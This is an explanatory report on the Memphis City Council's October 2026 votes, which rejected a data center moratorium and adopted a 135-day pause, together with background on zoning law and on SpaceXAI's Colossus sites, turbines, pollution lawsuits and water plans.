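# Memphis's October 2026 votes on new data centers: the defeated moratorium and the 135-day pause

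## What a moratorium is and who can impose one in Memphis

On 20 October 2026 the Memphis City Council rejected a long moratorium on new data centers on a 6-6 tie, then voted 7-5 to halt data center approvals for 135 days. Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had already built its Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. Sources disagree on the length of the defeated moratorium. Its sponsors introduced it in August as a one-year halt, and CBS News still gave that length on the night of the vote in *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* (2026). Gainor and Reiss (2026), in *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*, and the West Kentucky Star, in *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*, reported 18 months.

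### What a moratorium stops

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers with their cooling, backup power and other equipment. The Memphis ordinance's definition, which the Memphis Flyer printed in August, covers any facility "primarily designed for" servers, data storage, networking or telecommunications equipment, along with the substations, batteries and generators that serve it. The definition sets no minimum size, so it might cover a telephone company's switching building as well as a data center as large as Colossus.

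A moratorium is a temporary legal halt on accepting or approving applications for a kind of development while a government writes rules for it. A developer normally needs a building permit and, for a large project, the city's approval of a site plan, which shows where the buildings, driveways and drainage will go. If the land lies in a district that does not allow the project, the developer also needs a rezoning or a variance (an exception for one property). A moratorium can suspend any or all of these. Little Rock, Arkansas, suspended all of them in its data center ordinance, including both the review of applications and final approval. The narrower Memphis proposal would have blocked building permits and site plans for new data centers in the city, according to Hardiman in *Council committee passes data center pause*.

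Existing buildings stay open under such a halt. Protect Our Aquifer, a Memphis environmental group that supported the moratorium, told the Flyer that the measure would not "close or reverse" any facility already there. SpaceXAI's operating data centers are all in industrial districts, and Hardiman judged in *Memphis City Council to consider data center moratorium* that an ordinance was unlikely to affect them. Whether a moratorium covers expansions depends on how it is written. Little Rock exempted upgrades to existing industrial and commercial buildings as long as the work does not turn them into very large data centers.

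Cities usually turn to a moratorium when they find that their codes do not cover data centers. Knoxville adopted a one-year pause in July 2026, with no data center proposals pending, because its codes did not specifically define data centers (City of Knoxville, *City Council Approves North Waterfront Plan, Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). In Memphis, council member JB Smiley Jr., one of the moratorium's sponsors, said the city had no data center rules on noise, community investment or distance from schools and homes. Dries (2026) reported in *City Council talks data center pause and votes on new MATA board* that the year was meant for writing such rules into the local development code. The administrator of McMinnville, a smaller Tennessee city, called its moratorium "a responsible time-out" (Route Fifty, *Local Tennessee officials are putting data center plans on ice*, 2026).

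If a city announces stricter rules but doesn't pause development while it writes them, landowners with plans have a reason to file them at once. Lazarus (2003), in *Celebrating Tahoe-Sierra*, described this worry at Lake Tahoe, where planners feared that their work on a new land-use plan would set off a rush to build and ruin the lake before the plan took effect. Lazarus was co-counsel for the planning agency and hardly neutral, but the incentive he described is clear. The City of Norman, Oklahoma, likewise said in its *Ordinance No. 2526-70* that it wanted to preserve the status quo while consultants studied data centers and the council considered rules for them.

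### Zoning and the shared development code

Zoning is the set of local rules that determines which land uses may go in which districts. A by-right use is one that the zoning already allows. The owner still needs permits, but city staff issue them if the plans comply with the code, without a vote by elected officials.

SpaceXAI put the first Colossus in a former Electrolux factory, in an area already zoned for industry, when Memphis had no real regulations for data centers, according to the news site Word In Black. At the October meeting, council member Rhonda Logan said Musk could buy the land and open the facility because of its industrial zoning, and that "the only thing that we can do is land use." To have a say over the next data center on industrial land, the council has to change what the industrial districts allow, or suspend permits while it works on the change.

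The council cannot make that change alone. Memphis shares its zoning rules with the surrounding county in a single document, the Unified Development Code. Memphis and Shelby County (2010) adopted it jointly: the county commission approved the code on 9 August 2010 and the city council approved it the next day. An amendment passes through four sets of hands:

- The planning staff draft the change or report on it.
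- The Land Use Control Board, a joint city-county body, reviews it and makes a recommendation.
- The city council votes on it, and may alter it.
- The Shelby County Commission votes on it too, because the code applies across the county.

A rezoning of a single property also goes through the staff and the board before it reaches the council. Memphis City Council's *Ordinance No. 5970*, a 2026 example, records the board's recommendation and the planning division's report before the council's own review.

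An earlier round of amendments took about six months to get through the Land Use Control Board and the city council, longer than a 135-day halt, although most of the changes were clarifications. The board deliberated for three months before it approved the package on 12 April 2012, which Smart City Memphis described as the first step in "a rather complicated approval process." The council approved most of the package on 17 July and added a few items of its own, according to the blog post *Memphis UDC* (2012), and the county commission still had to agree.

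### Three readings and seven votes

A moratorium on city permits is an ordinary city ordinance, so it can become law without the county commission. A majority of the council must approve it in three separate votes, called readings. Chase Carlisle, then a council member, told the Daily Memphian in an argument over a different ordinance that the three readings exist "to give the public time to weigh issues and react" (*Council votes down adding mayoral runoff referendum to November ballot*). The readings also give members time to change their minds, since a member who votes yes on the first can vote no on the third.

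The council has thirteen members, and a majority means seven votes, no matter how many members are present. The Tri-State Defender reported that a proposal on where employees of the city's utility may live failed even though five members voted for it and only three against. An absence or an abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against.

An ordinance needs seven votes to pass, and Memphis has no tie-breaking step, so a 6-6 tie defeats it. The mayoral runoff proposal that Carlisle opposed failed 6-6 with one member absent. A resolution against deploying the National Guard in the city also failed on a tie, as Dries reported in *City Council votes down National Guard resolution* (2025). The long moratorium failed 6-6 on 20 October 2026, one vote short of passing. The 135-day pause passed 7-5, with exactly the number of votes it needed.

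Seven votes also override a mayor's veto. The council's attorney, Allan Wade, gave that advice during a 2020 dispute over a residency referendum, according to the Daily Memphian's *City Council Scorecard*.

### Who controls air, power and water

Many complaints about data centers in Memphis concern matters the council does not directly regulate. The Shelby County Health Department issues air permits, including those for gas turbines that generate electricity on site. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, distributes electricity that it buys from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power producer. MLGW also pumps and sells the city's water, while state environmental regulators oversee drinking water and discharges into rivers.

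The council has some influence over MLGW because it approves the utility's budget, rate increases and larger contracts. It has no similar influence over TVA or the state. A moratorium limits power and water use only indirectly, by withholding the permits needed to construct new buildings that would use them. Once a data center is running, the council's land-use powers help much less, and a resident with a complaint about turbine exhaust has to take it to the county health department.

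### Tennessee law and vested rights

Tennessee cities get their zoning power from the state. The Sycamore Institute (2026), a Tennessee policy research group, traces that power to federal court cases and legislation of the 1920s and to a 1935 state law. Cities with home-rule charters, such as Memphis, can also generally pass any law that does not conflict with state law, according to the Local Solutions Support Center. The state legislature could therefore take away the power to pause development.

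The best evidence that Tennessee cities can impose moratoriums is indirect. State law pauses the time limit on certain developers' rights whenever "a city enacts a moratorium on development or construction," according to *Development Moratorium* by MTAS, the University of Tennessee's advisory service for cities. This provision does not expressly give cities the power to impose moratoriums, but it would make little sense if they had no such power.

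A vested right is a developer's legal protection against rules adopted after its project was approved or begun. Tennessee courts used to grant this protection only once a builder had a permit and had done substantial construction or spent substantial money, according to the Southeast Tennessee Development District's *Vested Property Rights* (2025). Neighbors would object after a permit was issued, and a council could rezone the land before the builder had done enough work to be protected. The Mercatus Center, in *How to Streamline Housing Permitting in Tennessee*, gives this as the reason the legislature passed the Vested Property Rights Act of 2014. The act took effect on 1 January 2015, according to MTAS's *Vested Property Rights*.

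Under the 2014 act, the rules in force on the day a project was approved continued to apply to it. According to MTAS's *Vesting Rights and Periods*, this protection lasts three years for an approved development plan, five if the developer gets its permits and starts preparing the site within those three years, and up to ten once construction begins. For projects with several phases, it can last fifteen years.

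In 2025 the legislature moved the starting point earlier still. Since 1 July 2025, a vested right has begun when a developer submits a development plan or building permit application, instead of when it is approved, as before, according to FastDemocracy's (2025) summary. The bill passed the Senate 24-1 and the House 76-16. Knoxville-Knox County Planning has since drafted matching language for Knoxville's code, adding that a submission counts only if it meets the city's filing requirements.

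The 2025 change makes delay in passing a moratorium riskier for a city. Under the old rule, a city that heard of an unwelcome project could still act while the application was pending. Now the application itself may lock in the existing rules, so developers can file during the weeks a moratorium takes to pass through its readings. Norman's ordinance stops the city from accepting applications, but under one that only blocks permits, a developer could file during the pause and argue that its rights vested that day. Cities keep some exceptions. MTAS's *Development Standards Enforcement* lists the owner's written consent and, more usefully for a city, a written finding that the project seriously threatens public health or safety and that the developer cannot fix the threat within a reasonable time.

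### The Supreme Court on temporary bans

The US Constitution also limits moratoriums. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and the Supreme Court has long held that a regulation that goes too far can be a taking. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court held that a rule depriving land of all economically beneficial use is almost automatically a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners argued that a temporary ban also deprives land of all such use while it lasts. The planning agency had barred virtually all construction on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a regional plan.

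The Court ruled 6-3 against the landowners. In *Temporary Moratoria and Regulatory Takings Jurisprudence After Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council*, Firestone (2003) explains the Court's reasoning that a judge has to consider the whole property, including its future. Land under a temporary ban recovers its value when the ban ends, so the owner has not lost everything. The majority also worried that requiring compensation for every delay would make ordinary government too expensive or lead officials to rush their decisions. Courts must instead weigh three factors in each case: the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.

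The Court said that moratoriums of more than a year may well deserve "special skepticism," but it declined to make one year a limit. It treated length as one factor among several and noted that the trial court had found even the 32-month moratorium reasonable. The ruling addressed only the landowners' challenge to the moratorium as a whole, and the Court observed that some of them might have won if they had challenged its effect on their own lots.

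Property lawyers disliked the decision. John Armentano, in Farrell Fritz's *Changing Course* (2002), pointed out that the "permanent" ban in *Lucas* was a taking even though it had lasted less than two years, while the longer ban in this case was not. He feared that governments would label a ban temporary and keep extending it. He advised cities to impose moratoriums six months at a time, hold a hearing before each extension, and allow exemptions for owners in unusual hardship.

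The 135-day pause is short by these standards. A one-year moratorium would have reached the Court's threshold without exceeding it. An 18-month one would have exceeded it, making it more important for Memphis to show why the rules would take that long. Even so, a takings claim looks weak at any of these lengths. The Tahoe ban stopped nearly all building, whereas an owner of industrial land in Memphis who cannot build a data center for a year can still build a warehouse or a factory. Council member Janika White asked in August whether a moratorium would expose the city to lawsuits. It might well, since a developer has already sued Nashville over its pause. But a developer in Memphis would probably do better to rely on the state's vesting law than on a takings claim, and the case could depend on the date stamped on the developer's application.

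## How SpaceXAI built in Memphis, 2024 to August 2026

In early 2024 SpaceXAI, then called xAI, looked for a vacant factory. It had heard that a new data center could take up to two years to build, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, and it reportedly considered eight places around the country. Memphis had a former Electrolux plant in an industrial park in the southwest of the city, with heavy power lines already running to it. By August 2026 the company had two data centers running in the Memphis area, two more under construction and its own power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

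### Who knew in 2024

Ted Townsend, head of the Greater Memphis Chamber, pitched the city to Musk on a video call on 10 March 2024, according to Surrett's *Behind the Musk deal*. The chamber is a privately funded nonprofit that recruits companies to the area. Townsend told Forbes that Musk decided in roughly a week, and the chamber later praised its staff for lining up partners in less than three weeks. Work on the site began on 24 April with a new road, according to *Colossus 1*, one of the pages where the research group Epoch AI tracks data centers by satellite.

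Townsend told the public about the project six weeks later, at a press conference on 5 June, but would not give its location, citing "global security concerns," according to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024). Mayor Paul Young, the chamber and the utilities already knew, and MLGW officials had signed nondisclosure agreements. Several council members told the reporter they found out that day or the night before. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, whose district includes the factory, learned of it from the evening news.

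The company did not need the council's approval because the land was already zoned for industry, and it did not ask for a tax break. Memphis often cuts a new company's property taxes by as much as 75% for a set term, but applying for that cut would have brought the project before public officials. ProPublica reported that without an application, no government body had to review the project. The company paid more tax but avoided a public debate and the delay it might have caused. Colossus came online over Labor Day weekend, and Musk said the job had taken 122 days from start to finish.

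The chamber then acted as the company's local representative. It assigned five employees to what it called "round-the-clock concierge service," handled publicity and held at least 12 invitation-only meetings about the project, but no open ones. In June 2025 it mailed nearby residents postcards with the logos of nine agencies that it said oversaw the facility. Only two of them, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Shelby County Health Department, clearly oversee air quality and public health, and MLGW told ProPublica that listing it was an error. Bobby White, the chamber official who wrote the postcard's text, said he had used the word "regulatory" loosely. He also said he had advised activists that changing a company's behavior "comes down to changing the policy that allows for it."

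### The sites and their neighbors

SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI. Musk has since said the name will change again, to SpaceXSI (DCD, *Elon Musk confirms TeraFab discussions between SpaceX and TSMC*). The addresses in the table come from *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* (Strebig, 2026). The power figures for the two operating sites come from Epoch AI's page on Colossus 1 and its *Colossus 2*, and are estimates of the power the computers use, without cooling.

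| Site | Place | Dates | Power | State in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 3231 Paul R. Lowry Road, southwest Memphis | Work began April 2024; online September 2024 | 340 MW | Operating |
| Colossus 2 | 5420 Tulane Road, Whitehaven, Memphis | Land clearing February 2025; first computers running by October 2025 | 946 MW in June 2026; forecast of 1,531 MW in early 2027 | Operating and expanding |
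| Macrohardrr | 2400 Stateline Road, Southaven | Musk announced the purchase in December 2025 | Roughly 440 MW | Under construction |
| Minihard | 5414 Tulane Road, Memphis | Permit application March 2026; Musk named it in July 2026 | Roughly 440 MW | Under construction |
| No name yet | 8425 Tulane Road, Southaven | Southaven approved the design on 1 September 2026 | Unknown | Planned |

The figures for Macrohardrr and Minihard are rough. Musk said that each would hold 220,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, and SpaceX's stock market prospectus listed 220 megawatts for a group of 110,000. Adding the rows would not give a reliable total, because Epoch AI counts three buildings as Colossus 2, and the third, which had half a roof in June 2026, may well be Minihard. Musk put the whole complex at almost 2 gigawatts (2,000 megawatts) once the third building was ready, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s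 xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025). In 2024 MLGW expected the first site to need 150 megawatts at full capacity.

In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1's computing capacity and part of Colossus 2's.

Boxtown, a neighborhood about a mile from Colossus 1, comes up most often in the dispute. Formerly enslaved people founded it in the 1860s and later built homes from old boxcars. In a ZIP code that includes part of it, the median household income is just under $37,000 and the poverty rate is twice the city's. An oil refinery, a steel mill and a TVA gas plant were already nearby when Musk arrived. A 2020 University of Memphis study put life expectancy in South Memphis ten years lower than in other parts of the city. Colossus 2 and Minihard are in Whitehaven, another mostly Black part of Memphis. The Southaven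 power plant borders Colonial Hills, a mixed-income neighborhood where residents complain mainly about the noise.

Southaven, like Memphis, had no special rules for data centers. Its industrial zoning allows storage warehouses, including ones for "data storage," and the city treated the project at 8425 Tulane Road as one of these. Alderman Charlie Hoots, who cast the only vote against the design, told Strebig he wished the city had a data center ordinance "because we don't have any control of it."

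### Why the company brought its own turbines

A large data center usually waits years for a grid connection, because the utility must make sure other customers won't lose power. In 2024 MLGW had approved 50 megawatts for xAI, and the company needed TVA's consent for another 100. Rather than wait, it parked gas turbines beside the building. These machines resemble jet engines and burn natural gas to generate electricity. Each is about the size of a semitrailer, and a company can rent them and truck them in.

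The energy data firm Cleanview estimates that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a site the size of Colossus 1 would earn well over $3 billion by opening a year early.

After the company had a 150-megawatt substation running in Memphis, the Greater Memphis Chamber announced in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* that the temporary turbines would be removed. Around the same time, similar turbines began to appear at a former Duke Energy site in Southaven, Mississippi, according to a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm that has opposed the turbines from the start. They power Colossus 2, which is across the state line in Tennessee. Epoch AI suggests that the company may have put the turbines in Mississippi to get faster approval. By July 2026 the Southaven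 plant could generate about 1,775 megawatts, which put it among the largest power plants in Mississippi.

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. They also emit carbon monoxide, fine particles and formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The published totals are mostly calculations of what the machines could emit in a year, not measurements, and they rise with the number of machines:

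- For 27 turbines in Southaven, the NAACP's lawyers calculated more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, in Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.
- For 33 turbines, the NAACP's request for an injunction put the figure at 2,508 tons.
- For the larger fleet of summer 2026, the estimate in the court file was about 5,000 tons, with more than 40 tons of formaldehyde.

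An analysis that the plaintiffs filed in June ranked the plant as the largest source of pollution in the Memphis area, emitting five times as much as the airport. Actual emissions would equal these totals only if the turbines ran as much as the calculations assume, but they may still be high because the company has an interest in running the turbines hard.

### How many turbines

News reports have put the number of turbines anywhere from 15 to 69. Most of the figures agree once the Memphis and Southaven turbines are counted separately. Frank Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, used court exhibits to reconstruct much of the Southaven history in a letter to Musk. Bloomberg's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* adds a count for April 2026, and SuperTalk, a Mississippi radio network, reported the first turbine removals.

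| Date | Colossus 1, Memphis | Southaven power plant | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | At least 16 | | Pallone |
| September 2024 | At least 18 | | Michigan Public |
| Spring 2025 | 35 | | Scientific American |
| July 2025 | 15 with a permit | | Pallone |
| August 2025 | | 18 | Pallone |
| January 2026 | | 27 | Pallone |
| Mid-April 2026 | | 33 | Bloomberg |
| 9 May 2026 | | 57 | Pallone |
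| June 2026 | | 60 | Pallone |
| July 2026 | | 69 | Scientific American |
| Late August 2026 | | 58, after 11 removals | SuperTalk |

Word In Black mentioned "nearly 70" turbines in a passage about Boxtown, but the 69 turbines were in Southaven, several miles away. Two other counts are easily confused because both are 27: the temporary turbines in January 2026 and the permanent ones under construction in July. Pallone's letter says the number of turbines in Memphis grew to 35 between June 2025 and March 2026, which must be a mistake, since one of the reports it cites for that number appeared in April 2025.

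The one remaining disagreement is about the number of turbines in Southaven in May 2026. Company records show 57 by 9 May, but Mississippi regulators counted 46 that month. The regulators may have counted in the first days of May, or left out turbines that were on the site but not yet installed. The company's forecasts were less reliable than either count. On 6 September 2025, its consultant told the state that the company planned to have 17 turbines there, but 18 had already been on the site for a week.

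### Permits and lawsuits

The county health department in Memphis said in 2024 that it regulated such generators only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days. It referred questions to the EPA, which said it was "looking into the matter." All the turbines at Colossus 1 therefore ran without air permits at first. In January 2025, the company applied for a permit covering 15 permanent turbines. At the department's hearing in April, an xAI executive read a statement and left before residents could speak. The county granted the permit on 2 July, and the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed to the county's air pollution board.

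Under a similar rule in Mississippi, the state's Department of Environmental Quality let the company run portable turbines without air permits if it removed each one within 12 months. William Jerome, a Southaven alderman, told Scientific American, "So are they unpermitted? Yeah, but they're not illegal." The company's critics disagree, and in January 2026 the EPA supported them with a rule stating that even portable turbines count as stationary sources of pollution, which can need permits.

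The state later permitted 41 permanent turbines on the site, with a capacity of about 1,200 megawatts. More than 300 people came to the public hearing, and everyone who spoke opposed the permit. Environmental groups are challenging it. On 30 July 2026, just before the first temporary turbines reached their 12-month limit, the state agreed to let 13 of them run until the end of the year because the permanent plant was late. The agreement sets dates for removing all 69 temporary turbines, the last in July 2027. Krystal Polk, whose family home faces the plant, will still have the permanent turbines across the road after that.

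The NAACP sued in federal court in Mississippi on 14 April 2026, two months after its lawyers sent formal notice. It wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order better pollution controls and impose fines for each day of violation. The company argues that turbines on trailers are "mobile sources," like vehicles, so they don't need the permits a power plant needs. In June the US Justice Department joined the case on the company's side and asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that the military uses Grok, the company's chatbot.

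Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department take part in the suit but ruled on 20 October that it could not end the case on its own authority (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP to establish that it has that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). On 30 October Brown rejected the company's motion to dismiss, writing that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's clean air plan (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). That ruling removes the company's main defense for running the turbines without permits, but Brown has not yet decided whether the company broke the law.

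Southaven residents filed a separate class action over noise in June 2026. An acoustics firm had estimated in March that the plant's low-frequency noise could be four to 16 times as loud as the normal background noise in a quiet suburb, depending on distance. Mississippi also alleges that a SpaceXAI subsidiary began building a Southaven data center without water permits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026). The possible fines total $6.1 million, according to *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026).

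### What people have measured in the air

Air pollution measurements are much scarcer than emission estimates, and none establishes how much the turbines have harmed air quality. When the dispute began, South Memphis lacked an air monitor that residents had long wanted, and the county health department was still installing one in 2025.

Taylor Logsdon, one of the residents suing over noise, installed three air monitors at her home in Colonial Hills, Southaven. A preliminary analysis of four months of readings found fine particles above the EPA's daily health standard about a third of the time. But the monitors could not distinguish turbine exhaust from traffic or other smoke, and fine particles are a small part of what the turbines emit. Earthjustice estimates that the first 27 turbines could release up to 180 tons of fine particles a year, about a tenth as much as the nitrogen oxides they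 could release.

The company disagrees, and told SuperTalk in August 2026 that "current monitoring shows local air quality meets or exceeds EPA standards." The statement gives no pollutant, location or dates, so outsiders cannot compare it with Logsdon's readings.

The region's air was poor before Musk came. Researchers at the University of Memphis estimated in 2013 that the cancer risk from 13 airborne chemicals in southwest Memphis was four times the national average. The American Lung Association gave Shelby County and Southaven's DeSoto County failing grades for ozone for 2022 to 2024, a period mostly before the turbines. Opponents can fairly argue that such a place should not take on a large new source of pollution, but these older figures do not measure how much that source has added.

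### Water and the unfinished recycling plant

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which data centers often remove by evaporating water in cooling towers. MLGW said in 2024 that Colossus 1 would need about a million gallons of water a day at full capacity. The group Protect Our Aquifer said this was 3% of what the local wellfield could supply. The wells draw on the Memphis Sand Aquifer, an underground layer of water-bearing sand that supplies the city's drinking water. MLGW said residents would not notice the difference, but the group's science director thought the demand would stress the wellfield.

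The company responded with plans for a plant that would clean treated wastewater for use in cooling. In *Why we chose Memphis*, xAI promised to spend "well north of $80 million" on the plant and to save about 4.745 billion gallons of aquifer water a year. That saving assumes the plant runs at full capacity every day, since Oladimeji (2026) gives its capacity as 13 million gallons a day, or 4.745 billion a year. Colossus 1, at a million gallons a day, would account for less than a tenth of the saving. The rest depends on other users, mainly TVA's gas plant and the nearby steel mill, switching to recycled water.

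The schedule has slipped several times:

- **July 2024:** The heads of MLGW and the chamber said xAI was "verbally on the hook" for the plant.
- **September 2025:** Construction began.
- **April 2026:** The company stopped work. Musk wrote that it had to finish Colossus 2 first.
- **Early June 2026:** Company representatives told Pallone's staff that the delay would last four months, which meant a restart in August.
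- **Late June 2026:** Mayor Young said the company's president had committed to resuming by the first quarter of 2027. Residents asked for that in writing, as Johnson (2026), in *Public Urges Written Confirmation on Wastewater Treatment Facility*, reported.
- **September 2026:** A company letter promised a restart in January 2027. City officials later confirmed the date, according to The Daily Memphian's *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI’s wastewater-treatment plant will resume*.

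The city could do little to enforce the promise because it was not in a binding contract. Doug McGowen, MLGW's chief executive, told the council he learned of the stoppage "at the same time as everyone else." The city attorney, Tannera George Gibson, acknowledged that Memphis was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership." Young said "promises to this community are not optional," according to E&E News' *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms*. Sarah Houston, who runs Protect Our Aquifer, told the council that the plant needed another $100 million, less than Anthropic pays SpaceXAI in three days.

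Meanwhile, Colossus 1 has probably become more dependent on water. Epoch AI found that by February 2026 the company had disconnected or removed the site's air-cooled chillers, leaving only cooling towers. Colossus 2 mainly uses fans and sealed coolers, which need much less water, so the problem is mostly at Colossus 1.

### Jobs, taxes and the five-mile agreement

Colossus created fewer jobs than a factory of its size normally would. In 2024, MLGW gave a figure of 300 jobs without making clear how many were permanent. The chamber later estimated 500 well-paid jobs. The company says only that there will be "hundreds." For comparison, Microsoft says it employs about 50 people at each of its data centers.

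The tax revenue is more substantial, because the company pays the full rate on expensive equipment. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $12.9 billion for Colossus 1 and $35.8 billion for Colossus 2. The chamber predicted tens of millions of dollars in city and county property taxes in the first year and up to $100 million in the second. The company said it was paying $35 million for the 150-megawatt substation and $20 million for a second one, at no cost to MLGW. It has also promised repairs and sports fields at neighborhood schools.

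After the protests, Memphis passed an ordinance that sets aside 25% of the city's property tax revenue from SpaceXAI, up to $100 million, for ZIP codes within five miles of two of the data center sites. One percent of the money must go to environmental work. The set-aside for fiscal 2026 was $3.3 million, which the city proposed to divide among nine projects. The West Kentucky Star reported that the largest would provide $1.4 million for home repairs and other housing help, and that another would spend $500,000 to pay workers to clean up the neighborhood. The other seven would share the remaining $1.4 million.

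If $3.3 million is a quarter of the revenue, the city collected about $13 million from SpaceXAI that year. That is far below the forecast $100 million, though the forecasts also included county taxes and assumed further growth. The ordinance does not increase the taxes the company owes or limit its turbines or water use. KeShaun Pearson, who grew up near Boxtown and leads the group Memphis Community Against Pollution, told Scientific American that he wanted a moratorium as well as money.

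Southaven has had larger offers. Its mayor predicted more than 100 jobs and about $60 million in additional revenue for the city, county and schools. The company gave the city 69 acres and $40 million for new buildings in a land swap for the site at 8425 Tulane Road. Hoots voted against the design but called the deal an offer the city "couldn't really refuse."

### The fourth data center

On 29 July 2026 an X user posted drone footage of construction at the Colossus 2 complex. Musk replied that the building on the right was "Minihard," according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026). Hardiman (2026) reported this the next day in *SpaceXAI has built another Memphis data center*. Later accounts often date the announcement to early August.

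In March the company had applied for a permit for the building, a four-story, 312,000-square-foot structure costing $659 million, but its purpose was still unconfirmed. As at Colossus 1, the zoning allowed it without a council vote. JB Smiley Jr. said he and his colleagues learned from social media what the building was (Wittenberg, 2026, *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk’s xAI calls ‘home’*). Less than three weeks after Musk's post, Smiley brought the council a proposal to halt new data centers.

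## The proposal and its unanimous first vote, August 2026

The proposed moratorium first appeared on the agenda for the council's 18 August 2026 meeting. The day before the meeting, its sponsors had not yet explained it publicly, and the Memphis Flyer could not report how long it would last. The council had discussed zoning changes for data centers before, as Hardiman reported in *Could Memphis ban data centers?*, but had never considered a moratorium on them.

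Smiley told the council that he proposed the measure because of SpaceXAI's fourth data center. According to Wittenberg, he said that neither the members nor the residents had known about it. He wanted data center companies to treat the council with respect, and he said members could not claim to represent people if they did not do the job. But SpaceXAI had not needed the council's approval. Members would have to change the code to make the next developer come to the council first, and the moratorium would give them time to do it.

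### The three sponsors

News reports give two lists of sponsors. On 17 August the Memphis Flyer named Smiley, council chair Jana Swearengen-Washington and Yolanda Cooper-Sutton. A day later it listed Jerri Green in place of Cooper-Sutton, and Word In Black also named Green the following week. The list with Green is more reliable because by then the Flyer was quoting from the ordinance itself. An online petition, *Pass Memphis's Data Center Moratorium Now*, names Cooper-Sutton, but it dates from 17 August and repeats much of that day's Flyer article, so it probably took the names from there. Cooper-Sutton may have been an early sponsor whom Green replaced, or the first report may have been wrong.

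Green sponsored the moratorium while running for governor as the Democratic candidate. Cooper-Sutton would have been an obvious sponsor, since she represents the district that includes Colossus 1 and has opposed SpaceXAI since 2024. In a 2025 committee meeting, she told a company representative, Brent Mayo, that his boss "does not do good business," and Smiley cut off her microphone because she was getting personal. Cooper-Sutton then cast the only vote against selling land to the company for its wastewater recycling plant.

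### The permits it would have blocked

The ordinance's title refers to a temporary moratorium on the "acceptance, processing, approval, and issuance" of permits for zoning, land use, building and related infrastructure. The technology blog 512 Pixels quoted the title on the night of the first vote, in *Memphis Moves Forward on Proposed 12-Month Data Center Moratorium*. Hardiman, working from a copy of the ordinance, described its effect more narrowly, as blocking building permits and site plans.

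The difference matters because of the state's 2025 vesting law. If the moratorium only blocked permits, a developer could try to lock in the old rules by applying while it was in effect. That would be much harder if the city also stopped accepting applications, as the title indicates. Neither version would have helped against a developer that applied before the moratorium took effect.

All the August accounts give the length of the proposed halt as 12 months, while the city studied data centers and wrote rules on noise, pollution, distance from homes and other matters. Twelve months was the maximum. Allan Wade, the council's attorney, said on 1 September that the city would no longer need the moratorium once it had rules in place, and that "you can't continue a moratorium indefinitely," according to the Memphis Flyer.

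The only exemption mentioned in the August accounts would have let data centers already in operation stay open. Draft moratoriums in other cities are more detailed. Savannah, Georgia's includes "objective standards and criteria for exceptions" and a separate provision for vested rights, and Little Rock's includes a procedure for owners who seek relief. A similar procedure in Memphis would have given the city a way to settle an owner's complaint before it became a lawsuit.

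### What counts as a data center

The Memphis definition applies to any "building, structure, campus, or facility" designed primarily to house or run servers, data storage, networking equipment, telecommunications infrastructure or similar electronics. It sets no minimum size, so it might cover even small facilities.

A hospital's server room would probably fall outside the definition, because the hospital is the building that needs the permit and its primary purpose is treating patients. Someone could argue that the room is a "facility" of its own, but that reading would also classify nearly every new office building as a data center. A separate building for the hospital's servers would fit the definition, even if it were no bigger than a house.

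A telephone exchange would probably count as a data center, because its purpose is to house the equipment that connects calls and internet traffic, and the definition names both networking equipment and telecommunications infrastructure. An existing exchange could stay open, but a phone company would have to wait to build a new one. The same would apply to the small huts that hold equipment for fiber-optic lines. Little in the August debate suggests the sponsors wanted to stop phone companies from building either.

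The definition clearly covers hyperscale campuses, the very large data center complexes that cloud and AI companies build, and it includes the cooling systems, substations, batteries and backup generators that serve them. The turbines at Colossus were not backup generators, because the company used them as a main source of power while it waited for grid power, but they would probably still count as "supporting infrastructure." If so, the city could refuse building permits for a similar power plant, although the county health department would still decide on its air permit.

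Other cities have avoided this problem by treating small facilities differently. Savannah's moratorium starts at 10 megawatts, which would exclude almost any telephone exchange, and Little Rock's covers only hyperscale data centers. Birmingham, Alabama, drafted permanent rules with separate categories for data centers under 10,000 square feet, those inside office or commercial buildings, and fiber huts (Alabama Political Reporter, 2026). Memphis could have amended its moratorium to add a similar threshold without weakening its effect on a company like SpaceXAI.

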